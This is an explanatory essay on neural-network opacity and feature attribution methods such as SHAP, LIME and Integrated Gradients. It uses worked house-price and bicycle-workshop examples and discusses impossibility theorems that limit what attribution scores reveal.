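# Black-box neural networks and the difficulty of finding which input features shaped them

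## What "black box" means for a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A computer sets the weights by working through examples, and the network then turns new inputs into predictions, such as the price of a house, a diagnosis or the next word of a sentence. Each input consists of input features, which are single measured quantities such as a column of a table, a pixel or a word. Anyone with a copy of the network can print out all of its weights. But for a network of useful size, nobody can tell by reading them which input features the predictions depend on, or how the examples led to those values. People who call neural networks black boxes usually mean this.

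The difficulty is partly philosophical, but it also arises in ordinary work, when a network predicts worse than it should and someone wants to know which features in the dataset to keep, measure better or throw away. With simpler statistical models, it is obvious where to look for the answer.

### Where the coefficients go

Suppose an estate agent predicts house prices from floor area and distance to the city centre. With the price in thousands of euros, the area in square metres and the distance in kilometres, a linear model might be:

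price = 60 + 3 × area − 8 × distance

The numbers 3 and −8 are the coefficients, and they settle the question of influence for every house at once. One more square metre adds 3,000 euros to the prediction, and one more kilometre takes off 8,000. The units matter. If the agent measured distance in metres, the coefficient would shrink to −0.008 and the predictions would stay the same. To compare the two features, the agent also needs to know how much each one varies. If most houses differ by up to 40 square metres and 2 kilometres, area can move the prediction by 120,000 euros and distance by only 16,000. (All this describes the model, which may of course have the housing market wrong.)

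A neural network puts a layer of small calculations between the features and the price. The unit of calculation is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. One common activation function, ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), leaves a positive sum as it is and replaces a negative one with zero. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, define a network as the repeated composition of such neurons. The neurons between input and output form the hidden layers. Here is a network with one hidden layer of two neurons:

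neuron 1 = ReLU(area − 5 × distance − 40)

neuron 2 = ReLU(area + 5 × distance − 120)

price = 100 + 3 × neuron 1 − 2 × neuron 2

Three houses show what has happened to the coefficients.

| House | Area (m²) | Distance (km) | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Predicted price (thousand €) | Effect of one more m² | Effect of one more km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 2 | 30 | 0 | 190 | +3 | −15 |
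| B | 120 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 90 | +1 | −25 |
| C | 60 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

An extra square metre is worth 3,000 euros in house A, 1,000 in house B and nothing in house C, even though the weight connecting floor area to each neuron is always 1. No single number describes the effect of floor area, because the effect depends on which neurons are switched on, and that depends on the house. ReLU causes this dependence. Without it, the three lines reduce to price = 220 + area − 25 × distance, a linear model whose coefficients anyone can read.

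The same thing happens with real data. *Real-Time Clinical Decision Support Based on Recurrent Neural Networks* describes a network that predicts acute kidney injury in hospital patients. In its plots of each patient's predicted risk against the value of a single feature, the relationship looks quite different from one patient to the next. A regression coefficient for that feature would have averaged across these patients.

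With two neurons, a reader can still work through every case, since each neuron is either on or off and there are at most four combinations. Each further neuron can double that number. Later layers also take the outputs of earlier neurons as inputs, so their weights apply to learned features, the patterns the network computes from the input features, instead of directly to area or distance. Neuron 1 above computes something like "space, discounted for distance", which a person can understand. Such descriptions are hard to find for neurons in a large network. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, gives the example of the value 0.42 at neuron 456, which nobody can interpret.

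Linear models can also be hard to understand. Demichelis quotes a warning from the developers of LIME, a well-known explanation method, that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user will grasp why the model made it, even if they can inspect every weight. But a person can still look up the coefficient for any one feature in a linear model, whereas a network with hidden layers has no single coefficient for each feature.

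### How training sets the weights

The numbers in the network come from a training set, not from the estate agent. Here the training set would be a list of past sales with the features and true price of each house. Training starts with arbitrary, usually random, weights and improves them a little at a time. A loss function measures how wrong the predictions are. For prices, a common choice is the squared error.

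To improve the weights, the computer works out the gradient of the loss: the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This is gradient descent, and for a single weight the rule is:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient of the loss for that weight

Suppose house A sold for 200,000 euros. The network predicted 190,000, so in thousands of euros the error is −10 and the loss is 100. The gradient for the weight of 3 on neuron 1 is 2 × (−10) × 30 = −600, so with a learning rate of 0.00001 the weight rises to 3.006. The gradient for the weight that carries floor area into neuron 1 is 2 × (−10) × 3 × 80 = −4,800, so that weight rises from 1 to 1.048. Neuron 2 was off, so its weights don't change. After the full step, the network predicts about 202,000 euros for this house.

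The 3 in the second calculation is one of the weights that training adjusts. As Stein and Raidl point out, each update depends on the current state of the whole network and changes that state for the next update, which is one reason the history of a long training run is so hard to follow. When training stops, the developers try the network on a test set, which is made up of examples that were not used in training.

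People understand each of these training steps. Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, note that students in a first machine learning class often have to program the procedure themselves. They distinguish this procedure from the trained network, which people do not understand.

### Secrecy, lack of skill, and scale

"Black box" can also refer to other kinds of opacity, which have different remedies. In *How the machine thinks*, Burrell (2016) distinguished three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters and credit scoring. A company or state may keep its system secret. People may be able to inspect a system but lack the technical skill to understand it. Opacity can also arise from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they operate. Disclosure addresses secrecy and education addresses lack of skill, but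 neither would have produced a coefficient for floor area in the network above.

*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the blog digressionsimpressions, criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself. It treats the form that comes from algorithms and scale as a variant of an older idea, the philosopher Paul Humphreys's epistemic opacity. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given the kind of being they are. Humphreys was writing about computer simulations, which run through too many steps too quickly for any person or group to retrace in practice.

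What counts as "relevant" depends on the person. Humphreys observes that one reader of a mathematical proof may need a step that another finds too trivial to mention. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, builds on this and concludes that a system is opaque only to a particular person who wants to explain something. Zednik's example is a network that assesses loan applications. The bank teller who types in the data has to know what the fields for income and address require, and which output to pass on. The engineer who maintains the system needs to identify the quantities inside it that turn inputs into outputs, and to change them if necessary. An examiner wants to find out whether the system complies with anti-discrimination law. A list of weights would help few of these people. Even the engineer may find the learned features more useful, and these often do not correspond to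 individual weights.

This relativity helps explain a contrast that *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2022) draws between philosophers' pessimism about opaque models and the scientific breakthroughs researchers have made with them. Some purposes don't require knowing what happens inside the network. Duede and Davey argue that a mathematician can gain knowledge from a network's proof without knowing how the network found it, provided that a transparent proof-checking program confirms the proof. A person who wants to repair a house-price model is worse off, because the test set shows that the predictions are poor but not which features are to blame.

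For that person, a network with published weights is still a black box. Duede and Davey accept that published weights are transparent in what they call a numerically trivial sense, meaning that people can inspect the values but cannot survey them. From here on, "black box" means a system whose workings people do not understand, whether or not anyone is hiding them.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) argue in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks* that describing networks as black boxes is inappropriate at best. They reason that people designed and built these systems, and so know their mechanism, their purpose and the mapping from inputs to outputs that each one should approximate. They add that unpredictable behaviour does little to show that a network is a black box, because pendulums and databases sometimes behave unpredictably too.

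kripken (2026), a blogger with a background in computer science and neuroscience, accepts most of this and replies that it leaves out a level. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished the task a system performs, the algorithm by which it performs the task, and the physical implementation. For a neural network people know the task and the arithmetic, and the algorithm in between is what they have to discover. kripken's illustration is a chess program. An opponent who knows that the program looks only three moves ahead can prepare a threat that takes four. Knowing that the program plays chess, or that it runs on a certain processor, gives no such advantage.

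Guest and colleagues also ask, in a passage that kripken quotes, why understanding one unit should not carry over to thousands. The house-price network suggests an answer. Each of its two neurons is easy to understand, but neither alone determines how much an extra square metre adds to the price of a given house. When neuron 1 is on, an extra square metre adds 3,000 euros if neuron 2 is off and 1,000 if neuron 2 is on. I think kripken is right that much of the disagreement is about the word "understanding".

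The outcome of this debate hardly matters for the question of features, because nothing that Guest and colleagues say people know would show the estate agent which columns the predictions depend on.

### Prediction opacity and learning opacity

Stein and Raidl divide what remains unknown into two parts: prediction opacity, which is not knowing what the trained network's outputs rest on, and learning opacity, which is not understanding how training produced the weights. They define learning opacity broadly enough to include questions such as why one training run converges faster than another. They also cite a narrower term from the philosopher Anders Søgaard, "training-opacity", which means that expert humans cannot say, upon inspection, how the training data induced the network's parameters. This narrower notion is the one relevant to input features.

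A network can have one kind of opacity without the other. The two-neuron network has almost no prediction opacity, since four cases cover everything it can do. But someone who had only its equations could not work out from the 3 and the −2 which house sales had produced them. Stein and Raidl stress that even a network's designers, who have the data, the code and the settings, may not understand how it learned. They expect progress on learning opacity to help with prediction opacity, because learning produces the finished function.

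### Three questions in one phrase

When people ask which features "drove the weights" of a network, they may be asking any of these:

1. Which input features produced this particular output?
2. Which input features does the network rely on across a whole dataset?
3. Which features of the training data shaped the weights?

The first two questions concern prediction opacity. Demichelis describes them as the local approach, which explains why the bank's system rejected this applicant, and the global approach, which explains what information matters for getting a loan in general. *Biological interpretation of deep neural network for phenotype prediction* makes the same division for networks that predict disease from gene activity. The question about the weights concerns learning opacity, and its answer need not be an input feature.

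The answers can differ widely, as they do in the house-price network. The network predicts a price of 190 for house A and 90 for house B, although house B is much larger. If house A were 10 kilometres out, like house B, its predicted price would fall to 80. If it had house B's floor area instead, its predicted price would rise to 290. So house B's low predicted price comes from its distance.

Suppose nearly all the houses in the dataset have between 60 and 100 square metres and lie between 1 and 3 kilometres from the centre. Within those limits, neuron 1 is always on and neuron 2 is always off. Differences in floor area can change the prediction by up to 120,000 euros, and differences in distance by only up to 30,000, so across the dataset the network relies mainly on floor area.

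Suppose that 2 in every 100 houses in the training set have a sea view and sold for about a million euros more than the rest, but the table has no column for sea views. At some point in training, the network is off by about 10,000 euros on ordinary houses and by about a million on these. The gradient of a squared error is proportional to the error, so, other things being equal, each sea-view house contributes a hundred times as much to the weight update as an ordinary one, and the two together contribute more than the other 98. The sea view has done much to shape the weights, but no study of the two input features would reveal it.

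Such influence can also be very hard to spot in the data. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment by Koh and Liang, who made a change to one training image that was too small for the eye to detect. The network trained with the altered image changed its predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

All three answers are useful to someone trying to improve results. If one prediction is badly wrong, it helps to know which features produced it, because one of them may contain a typing error. To decide which columns to drop or measure more carefully, they need to know what the network relies on across the dataset. Deciding which records to correct, remove or collect more of requires knowing what in the training data shaped the weights. For the estate agent, the most useful repair is probably to add a column for sea views, which neither of the answers "distance" and "floor area" would have suggested.

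## How a score is given to each input feature

An attribution method gives each input feature a score in place of the coefficient that a neural network lacks. The methods described here analyze a trained network without changing its weights, so they address what a prediction depends on, not what shaped the weights during training.

One very small network is enough to show how they differ:

f(x1, x2) = x1 − ReLU(x1 − x2)

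If x1 is larger than x2, the ReLU term subtracts the excess, and otherwise it subtracts nothing, so the output is always the smaller of the two inputs. Suppose x1 is the number of bicycle frames in a workshop and x2 is the number of pairs of wheels. With 2 frames and 1 pair of wheels, the workshop can build 1 bicycle, so f(2, 1) = 1. How much of that bicycle is due to the frames, and how much to the wheels?

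Depending on the method and its settings, the scores for frames and wheels can be (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5), (1, 1) or (0, 0), all without any error in the arithmetic. Methods often disagree about real networks too. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such differences to five choices:

- the value function, which defines the output when some features are absent
- the reference, or baseline, with which the method compares the input
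- the path that the method follows from the baseline to the input
- the perturbation distribution, which determines the altered inputs to try
- the conservation rule, which governs how credit passes back through the layers of the network

A method may need only one or two of these, but they conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

### The gradient

The closest thing to a coefficient in a network is the gradient of the output with respect to the input features, although it varies from input to input (training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights):

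score of feature i = ∂f/∂xᵢ

At (2, 1) the gradient is (0, 1), so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 1. A small change in x1 leaves the output unchanged, while a small increase in x2 raises it by the same amount. Some people multiply each gradient by the value of its feature, which here gives the same scores, 0 × 2 = 0 and 1 × 1 = 1. The calculation takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network.

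These scores are useful to a manager deciding what to buy next, but they don't explain well where the existing bicycle came from, because frames would also score 0 if the network ignored them completely.

The same thing happens in large networks when the output has levelled off. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Attributing a deep network's prediction to its input features* describes a photograph that an image network scored 0.999961 for "fireboat". The gradients multiplied by the pixel values added up to only 0.000046. As the researchers brightened the image from black, the score climbed steeply and then flattened at about a fifth of full brightness, so there was almost no slope at the actual photograph.

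### Replacing a feature

Occlusion makes a large change instead of a tiny one. It replaces a feature with a reference value and records how far the output falls:

score of feature i = f(x) − f(x with feature i replaced)

With zero as the replacement, f(0, 1) and f(2, 0) are both 0, so frames and wheels each score 1. The scores add up to 2 although there is only one bicycle, because the bicycle can't be built without both parts. These scores are right for someone who wants to know how many bicycles would be lost if the delivery of either part failed. For n features, the method needs n + 1 runs of the network. With images, people usually cover a patch of pixels at a time.

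Permutation importance applies the same idea to a whole dataset. It shuffles one column among the rows, leaves the other columns in place, and measures how much worse the predictions become:

importance of feature i = loss with column i shuffled − loss with the original data

Suppose the dataset contains this workshop and a second one with 4 frames, 3 pairs of wheels and 3 bicycles. The network predicts both correctly, so its loss is 0. If we swap the two rows' numbers of frames, the inputs become (4, 1) and (2, 3) and the predictions become 1 and 2. The second prediction is off by one, so the mean squared error is 0.5. If we swap the wheels instead, the predictions are 2 and 1 rather than the correct 1 and 3, and the error is 2.5. Across these two workshops, accuracy depends more on the wheels.

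In practice, people average the score over several shuffles, each of which takes one run over the dataset per feature. This score is the most direct one for the estate agent in the earlier example, who wants to know which columns matter, because it is measured in prediction error. Unlike the other methods, it requires the true prices.

### LIME

LIME switches off several features at once. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the procedure. The program makes many altered copies of one input, with different features switched off in each, and runs the network on all of them. It then fits a linear model g to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In other words, it looks for the g that minimizes

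Σ closeness of copy × (f(copy) − g(copy))²

plus a penalty for using many features. The coefficients of g are the scores. Closeness falls off exponentially with the squared distance from the original, at a rate that the user sets. To switch off part of an image, LIME greys out a patch. In a text, it removes a word.

The workshop has only four possible copies. The output is 1 when both frames and wheels are present and 0 otherwise. If a copy's weight halves for each part switched off, the best linear fit gives frames and wheels scores of 0.67 each. If all four copies have equal weight, the scores are 0.5 each. As the weight concentrates near the original, the scores approach 1 each, as in occlusion. The scores therefore depend on how the copies are weighted, which is not a property of the network.

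No straight line fits the four outputs exactly. With the halving weights, g predicts 0.89 for the original input instead of 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist when a model's output curves sharply near the input, and they suggest reporting how well g fits. LIME runs the model once per copy. With 5,000 copies, it took under three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees. Explaining the predictions of a large image network of the time took about ten minutes per image.

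### The Shapley value and SHAP

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the earnings of a team among its members. Imagine the members arriving one at a time, and credit each with the rise in earnings at that moment. Since the order matters, average over all possible orders. For a network, the features are the members, and the value function v(S) is the output when only the features in a set S are present. With n features in total and s of them in S, the score is

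φᵢ = Σ [s! (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out feature i. The fraction with the factorials is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order.

The simplest value function sets absent features to their baseline values. With an empty workshop, (0, 0), as the baseline, if the frames arrive first, they add nothing, and the wheels then add one bicycle. If the wheels arrive first, the frames add the bicycle instead. Averaging over the two orders gives (0.5, 0.5), a sensible division if two suppliers want to share the credit for a product that needed them both.

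In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating Shapley values. They showed that LIME and several other methods share one form, a sum of a constant and one score for each feature present. They argued that, within this form, only Shapley values meet three conditions: the scores and the constant add up to the output, absent features score zero, and a feature's score never falls if the model changes so that the feature's contribution stays the same or grows in every combination of features.

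But the conditions assume that the value function has already been chosen. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) argues that there are several ways to define it, that they give very different results, and that this makes the uniqueness of Shapley values meaningless.

The exact calculation requires the output for every possible set of features. Twenty features have about a million possible sets, and an image has thousands of pixels. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's estimation methods, therefore samples sets and fits a linear model, as LIME does. Its weights make the fit exact when all features are present and when none are. In the workshop example, this makes the two scores add up to 1, and each part gets half because neither yields anything alone.

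### Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with flat outputs by adding up gradients over a whole path. Their method, Integrated Gradients, moves in a straight line from a baseline b to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(b + α(x − b)) dα

The path from (0, 0) to (2, 1) represents a stock growing steadily from nothing. It runs through the points (2α, α), where α is the fraction of the way covered. There are more frames than wheels all along the path, so wheels always limit production and the gradient is always (0, 1). The scores are therefore 2 × 0 = 0 for frames and 1 × 1 = 1 for wheels.

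The plain gradient gave the same scores as Integrated Gradients, but the two methods differ where the output flattens. Suppose the output is the smaller of x and 5. At x = 8, the gradient is 0, but Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives x a score of 5, because the output rises from 0 to 5 over the first five eighths of the path from the baseline to x.

Sundararajan and colleagues compared Integrated Gradients with the Shapley value on this function, the smaller of two inputs, and called a preference for either result "somewhat subjective". Sundararajan and Najmi explain that if you divide each feature into thin slices and add up the Shapley values of its slices, the total approaches the feature's Integrated Gradients score as the slices get thinner, provided the function is smooth. In the example here, the Shapley value adds all the frames in one step and all the wheels in another,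 while Integrated Gradients increases both together gradually.

A computer approximates the integral by a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient calculations usually brought the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. The method does not work for decision trees, which have no useful gradient.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses a conservation rule instead of a path. It passes the output back layer by layer as credit, keeping the total constant. A common rule divides a neuron's credit in proportion to what each input added to its sum. In the workshop network, the output of 1 consists of 2 from x1 directly and −1 from the ReLU neuron. The neuron's own sum is 2 − 1, so its credit of −1 is split into −2 for x1 and +1 for x2. With the direct 2 included, x1 (frames) gets 0 in total and x2 (wheels) gets 1.

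LRP needs only one backward pass, but its scores can depend on the network's implementation. Sundararajan and colleagues describe two small networks that produce the same output for every input but receive different LRP scores.

### Completeness, linearity and cost

Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value with a fixed baseline both have a property called completeness:

sum of all scores = f(x) − f(baseline)

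Shapley values add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output because, whatever order the features are added in, the successive changes in output sum to that difference. Integrated Gradients scores have the same total by the fundamental theorem of calculus. The workshop scores add up to 1 under both methods, while the occlusion scores add up to 2 and the LIME scores, with halving weights, add up to 1.33.

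According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), the size and sign of a score get their meaning from completeness, the requirement that the scores sum to the difference in outputs between the input and the baseline. A score of 0.5 credits a feature with raising the output by 0.5. In a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein, Sundararajan and colleagues could therefore report that pairs of bonded atoms accounted for 46% of the network's score for one molecule and all other pairs for −3%. Completeness also helps check the calculation, since more steps along the path are needed if the scores don't sum to the difference in outputs. But it does not fix how to divide the total among the features. If two features' scores must sum to 1, both (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) satisfy it.

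Linearity applies to a network that is a weighted sum of other networks. If f = a × f₁ + b × f₂, each feature's score for f must be a times its score for f₁ plus b times its score for f₂. When the outputs of several networks are averaged, as in an example in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022), each feature's score is the average of its scores for those networks.

The workshop network is the difference of two functions, x1 and ReLU(x1 − x2). With baseline (0, 0), the Shapley values are (2, 0) for the first function and (1.5, −0.5) for the second, and subtracting gives (0.5, 0.5). Integrated Gradients gives (2, 0) and (2, −1), and subtracting gives (0, 1). Both methods satisfy linearity, so linearity does not decide between them either. Impossibility theorems show that no method can have certain combinations of desirable properties.

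The table arranges the methods by the choice that matters most for each. For the gradient, the reference is in effect a point right next to the input. Permutation importance belongs with occlusion, but Sarpong and Commey's survey doesn't include it because the survey covers scores for single predictions.

| Method | Main choice | What it scores | Cost for n features | Frames, wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
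| Gradient | Reference | One output | One backward pass | 0, 1 |
| Occlusion | Perturbation distribution | One output | n + 1 runs | 1, 1 |
| Permutation importance | Perturbation distribution | A dataset | n runs over the dataset per shuffle | 0.5, 2.5 (two workshops) |
| LIME | Perturbation distribution | One output | One run per copy, often thousands | 0.67, 0.67 (halving weights) |
| Shapley value | Value function | One output | 2ⁿ runs if exact, fewer with sampling | 0.5, 0.5 |
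| Integrated Gradients | Reference and path | One output | Usually 20 to 300 gradients | 0, 1 |
| LRP | Conservation rule | One output | One backward pass | 0, 1 |

### Choosing a baseline

The scores of (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) assume an empty workshop as the baseline. Other baselines can give different scores for the same network and input. With a baseline of (1, 1), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value both give (0, 0). One frame and one pair of wheels are already enough for one bicycle, and the second frame adds nothing, so there is no difference in output to divide. With a baseline of (0, 1), which has wheels but no frames, both methods give (1, 0), so the frames get all the credit.

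Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline that contains no signal and produces an output near zero, such as a black image for a network that recognizes objects. But Integrated Gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so with a black baseline, a black pixel always scores 0, even if the network recognizes the object by its blackness.

In tabular data, a baseline of zero may have no particular meaning. In *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) describe a linear model that makes a prediction about a man from his height, weight and gender. If the table codes men as 0, gender gets a score of 0. If it codes them as 1, gender gets a score of −10, although the two models make identical predictions. Using the average of each column as the baseline removes the discrepancy, but the man is then compared with someone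 half male and half female.

Being able to choose the baseline can also be useful. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that for a rejected loan applicant, the baseline should match the applicant on features the applicant cannot change, such as age, so that only the features the applicant can change receive credit. Someone investigating why a network badly mispriced a house could use a similar house that it priced well as the baseline. The scores would then divide the difference between the two predicted prices among the features.

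### Two ways to make a feature absent

Where no single baseline stands out, people average over many, usually rows of the dataset. They can do this in two ways. *Marginal* Shapley values draw the absent features from the dataset without regard to the features that are present. *Conditional* Shapley values draw them only from cases that match the features present:

marginal: v(S) = average of f with the features in S fixed and the rest drawn from any row

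conditional: v(S) = expected value of f(X), given that X agrees with x on the features in S

The two agree if the features are independent. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) proves that marginal values equal the average of the single-baseline Shapley values over all the rows.

The results can differ sharply when features are collinear. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives the simplest case, which can be put in terms of houses. Let x1 be 1 for a house with a garage and 0 for one without, and suppose half the houses have garages. A second feature, x2, is an exact copy of x1, but the network uses only x1: f(x1, x2) = x1. For a house with a garage, the output is 1 and the average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two features.

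Consider a network that outputs the value of x1 and never reads x2, in data where x2 always equals x1. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average of 0.5. The marginal method credits this whole difference to x1. Fixing x2 at 1 while drawing x1 at random leaves the average output at 0.5, so x2 scores 0. Under the conditional method, knowing that x2 is 1 reveals that x1 is also 1, so the expected output rises to 1. Whichever feature is fixed first gets 0.5 and the other gets 0. Averaged over both orders, each scores 0.25, so x2 gets half the credit even though the network never reads it.

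Janzing and colleagues consider this a mistake. A person can set a program's inputs to any values, however those quantities are related in the world, and marginal values measure what happens to the output. The usual objection is that the program then has to evaluate impossible inputs, such as a house with a garage in one column and none in the other, and nothing in training determined what the network should do with these.

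Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice depends on the purpose. They tried both methods on two problems. For the first, they trained a model to predict loan defaults, ranked each applicant's features by score, and set the top ones, up to ten, to their average values. Changing a feature that the model does not use has no effect, so the predicted risk fell much further with the marginal rankings, which are in this sense true to the model.

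The second problem used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model was a lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Conditional rankings recovered more of the 40 genes because they were true to the data, also giving credit to genes the lasso had ignored. Each of the two tests measures a property that the better-scoring method was designed to have, so together they support using the methods for different purposes but don't show that either is better in general.

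Conditional values can give credit to a feature the model doesn't use, which can help or mislead an auditor. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict deaths without using body mass index, but the index still received credit because it correlates with waist size and other features. They point out that this could expose a model that reconstructs a sensitive feature from its correlates. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could wrongly conclude that the model uses a forbidden feature.

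Conditional values are also harder to compute, because the conditional distribution is usually unknown. Estimating it directly from the data can fail badly. In the dataset of two workshops, either number identifies the workshop, so the conditional scores for (2, 1) are (−0.5, −0.5), whatever role each part plays. (They are negative because this workshop builds one bicycle and the average is two.) The marginal scores are (−0.25, −0.75). Sundararajan and Najmi show that such equal scores arise whenever none of an input's values occur elsewhere in the data. In a diabetes dataset, a tiny amount of noise gave all ten features identical scores.

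The second workshop's marginal scores are (0.25, 0.75), so each feature's scores average to zero over both workshops. People therefore score a whole dataset by averaging the absolute values, which here gives 0.25 for frames and 0.75 for wheels. This ranks wheels above frames, as permutation importance does.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the choice between the conditional and marginal versions a source of controversy, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional version as standard. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP by the conditional version but proposed the marginal one as an approximation, and Sarpong and Commey list the marginal version as Kernel SHAP's default. Two people who report "SHAP values" may therefore have used different versions.

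A nonzero marginal score, if calculated exactly, proves that the network uses the column. A conditional score may mean only that the column carries information about something the network uses, but that can still help someone trying to improve results on a dataset decide what to measure next time. In the garage example, the agent could tell from marginal scores that blanking out the second column would not change any prediction, and from conditional scores that either column could have supplied the information.

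## What has been proved about the limits of attribution

Attribution scores that satisfy completeness divide a difference in outputs among the input features, but people often want to know what the network would do if a feature changed. For example, a large positive score for floor area seems to imply that the network would predict a higher price for a slightly larger house.

Two functions of a single feature show why this doesn't follow:

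f(x) = x

g(x) = 3x − 2x²

The functions f and g both equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 1. Since x is the only feature, every complete method with a baseline of 0 gives it a score of 1 at x = 1 for both functions. But if x rises from 1 to 1.1, f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88, because g peaks at x = 0.75. Someone who has only the score cannot tell which function it came from.

### The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues

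The best-known general result of this kind comes from *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), which Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user has a question with two possible answers, such as whether a small increase in floor area would raise the predicted price of this house. The user looks at the scores and answers yes or no by some rule, which may involve chance. Two numbers describe how good the rule is:

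- sensitivity: the probability of answering yes when the true answer is yes
- specificity: the probability of answering no when the true answer is no

Both are worst cases, calculated for whichever network in the class suits the rule least. A user who ignores the scores and answers yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. For any such guesser the two add up to 1, and for a perfect rule they add up to 2. The theorem is that, if the attribution method is complete and linear, every rule satisfies

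specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

so in the worst case no way of reading the scores beats guessing.

The theorem makes two assumptions. The first is that the question concerns the network's behaviour in a limited range around the input, with the baseline at least partly outside that range. The second is that the class of possible networks contains functions that behave one way inside the range and another way outside it. Piecewise linear functions with enough bends satisfy the second assumption, and ReLU networks compute functions of this type.

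The idea of the proof is to look at networks that are sums of one function per feature, f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) and so on. For these, linearity means that each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole network. Completeness then fixes that score:

score of feature i = fᵢ(xᵢ) − average of fᵢ over the baseline

The formula depends on the value of fᵢ at the input but not on its slope there. For any shape of fᵢ near the input and any target score, changing the function further away can shift its average over the baseline until the score matches the target. Two networks can therefore have identical scores for every feature even though the true answer is yes for one and no for the other. If the user's rule returns yes for those scores with probability p, its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity is at most 1 − p, and the inequality follows.

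Bilodeau and colleagues also apply the result to the search for spurious features, where the user wants to know whether the network responds to a feature at all near the input. For the function x − x², x gets a score of 0 at x = 1 with a baseline of 0, even though the output falls as x rises. The opposite error occurs with the earlier example, the smaller of x and 5. Integrated Gradients gives x a score of 5 at x = 8, although no small change in x has any effect. A nonzero marginal score still proves that the network uses the column somewhere, but not that it responds to the column near this input.

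### Trained networks and direct queries

A worst-case theorem does not show whether the networks people train resemble the ones in the proof, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained networks on tabular and image datasets and tested what a user could infer from the scores. On most tasks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing. Simpler methods sometimes did better on the tabular datasets. Nobody designed these networks to defeat an attribution method, so the problem is evidently not limited to contrived functions. But the tests concern how a network responds when a feature changes, and a method that fails them could still be useful for other purposes, such as finding columns that a network never uses.

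*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also shows that a user who can state their question exactly can answer it by running the network. For example, to find out whether ten more square metres would raise the predicted price of a house, an estate agent can enter both areas and compare the two outputs, which gives a definite answer.

Questions about several features at once take more trials to answer. Suppose the agent wants to know whether some combination of small changes would make the predicted price collapse. The agent can try random combinations, but the guarantee is only a probability that grows with the number of trials. If the collapse occurs in a region that covers 40% of the range of each of ten features, a random point lands there with probability 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 9,500, so the agent needs about 22,000 points for a 90% chance of hitting the region at least once. A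 small network for tabular data can evaluate that many in seconds. With 20 features, the agent would need more than 200 million points, and for the pixels of an image the approach is infeasible unless the question concerns only a few of them.

The agent also has to define the question by deciding how much each feature may change and which others change with it. Attribution methods are attractive partly because they seem to make this decision unnecessary.

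### Which methods the theorem covers

Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem is about what users can infer from the scores of a method that has both completeness and linearity. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does the Shapley value with a fixed baseline, so *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) is wrong to say that Bilodeau and colleagues proved the two "cannot coexist".

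Some theorems show that requirements for attribution methods conflict. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) gives a simple example. If features that a function ignores must score 0, the scores cannot always add up to the function's output with no baseline subtracted. A function that outputs 5 for every input ignores all its features, so their scores would all have to be 0 and also add up to 5. The same paper proves that no method can combine completeness, linearity, zero scores for ignored features and a strong form of symmetry. Such results rule out methods with certain combinations of properties, whereas Bilodeau's theorem limits methods that people already use.

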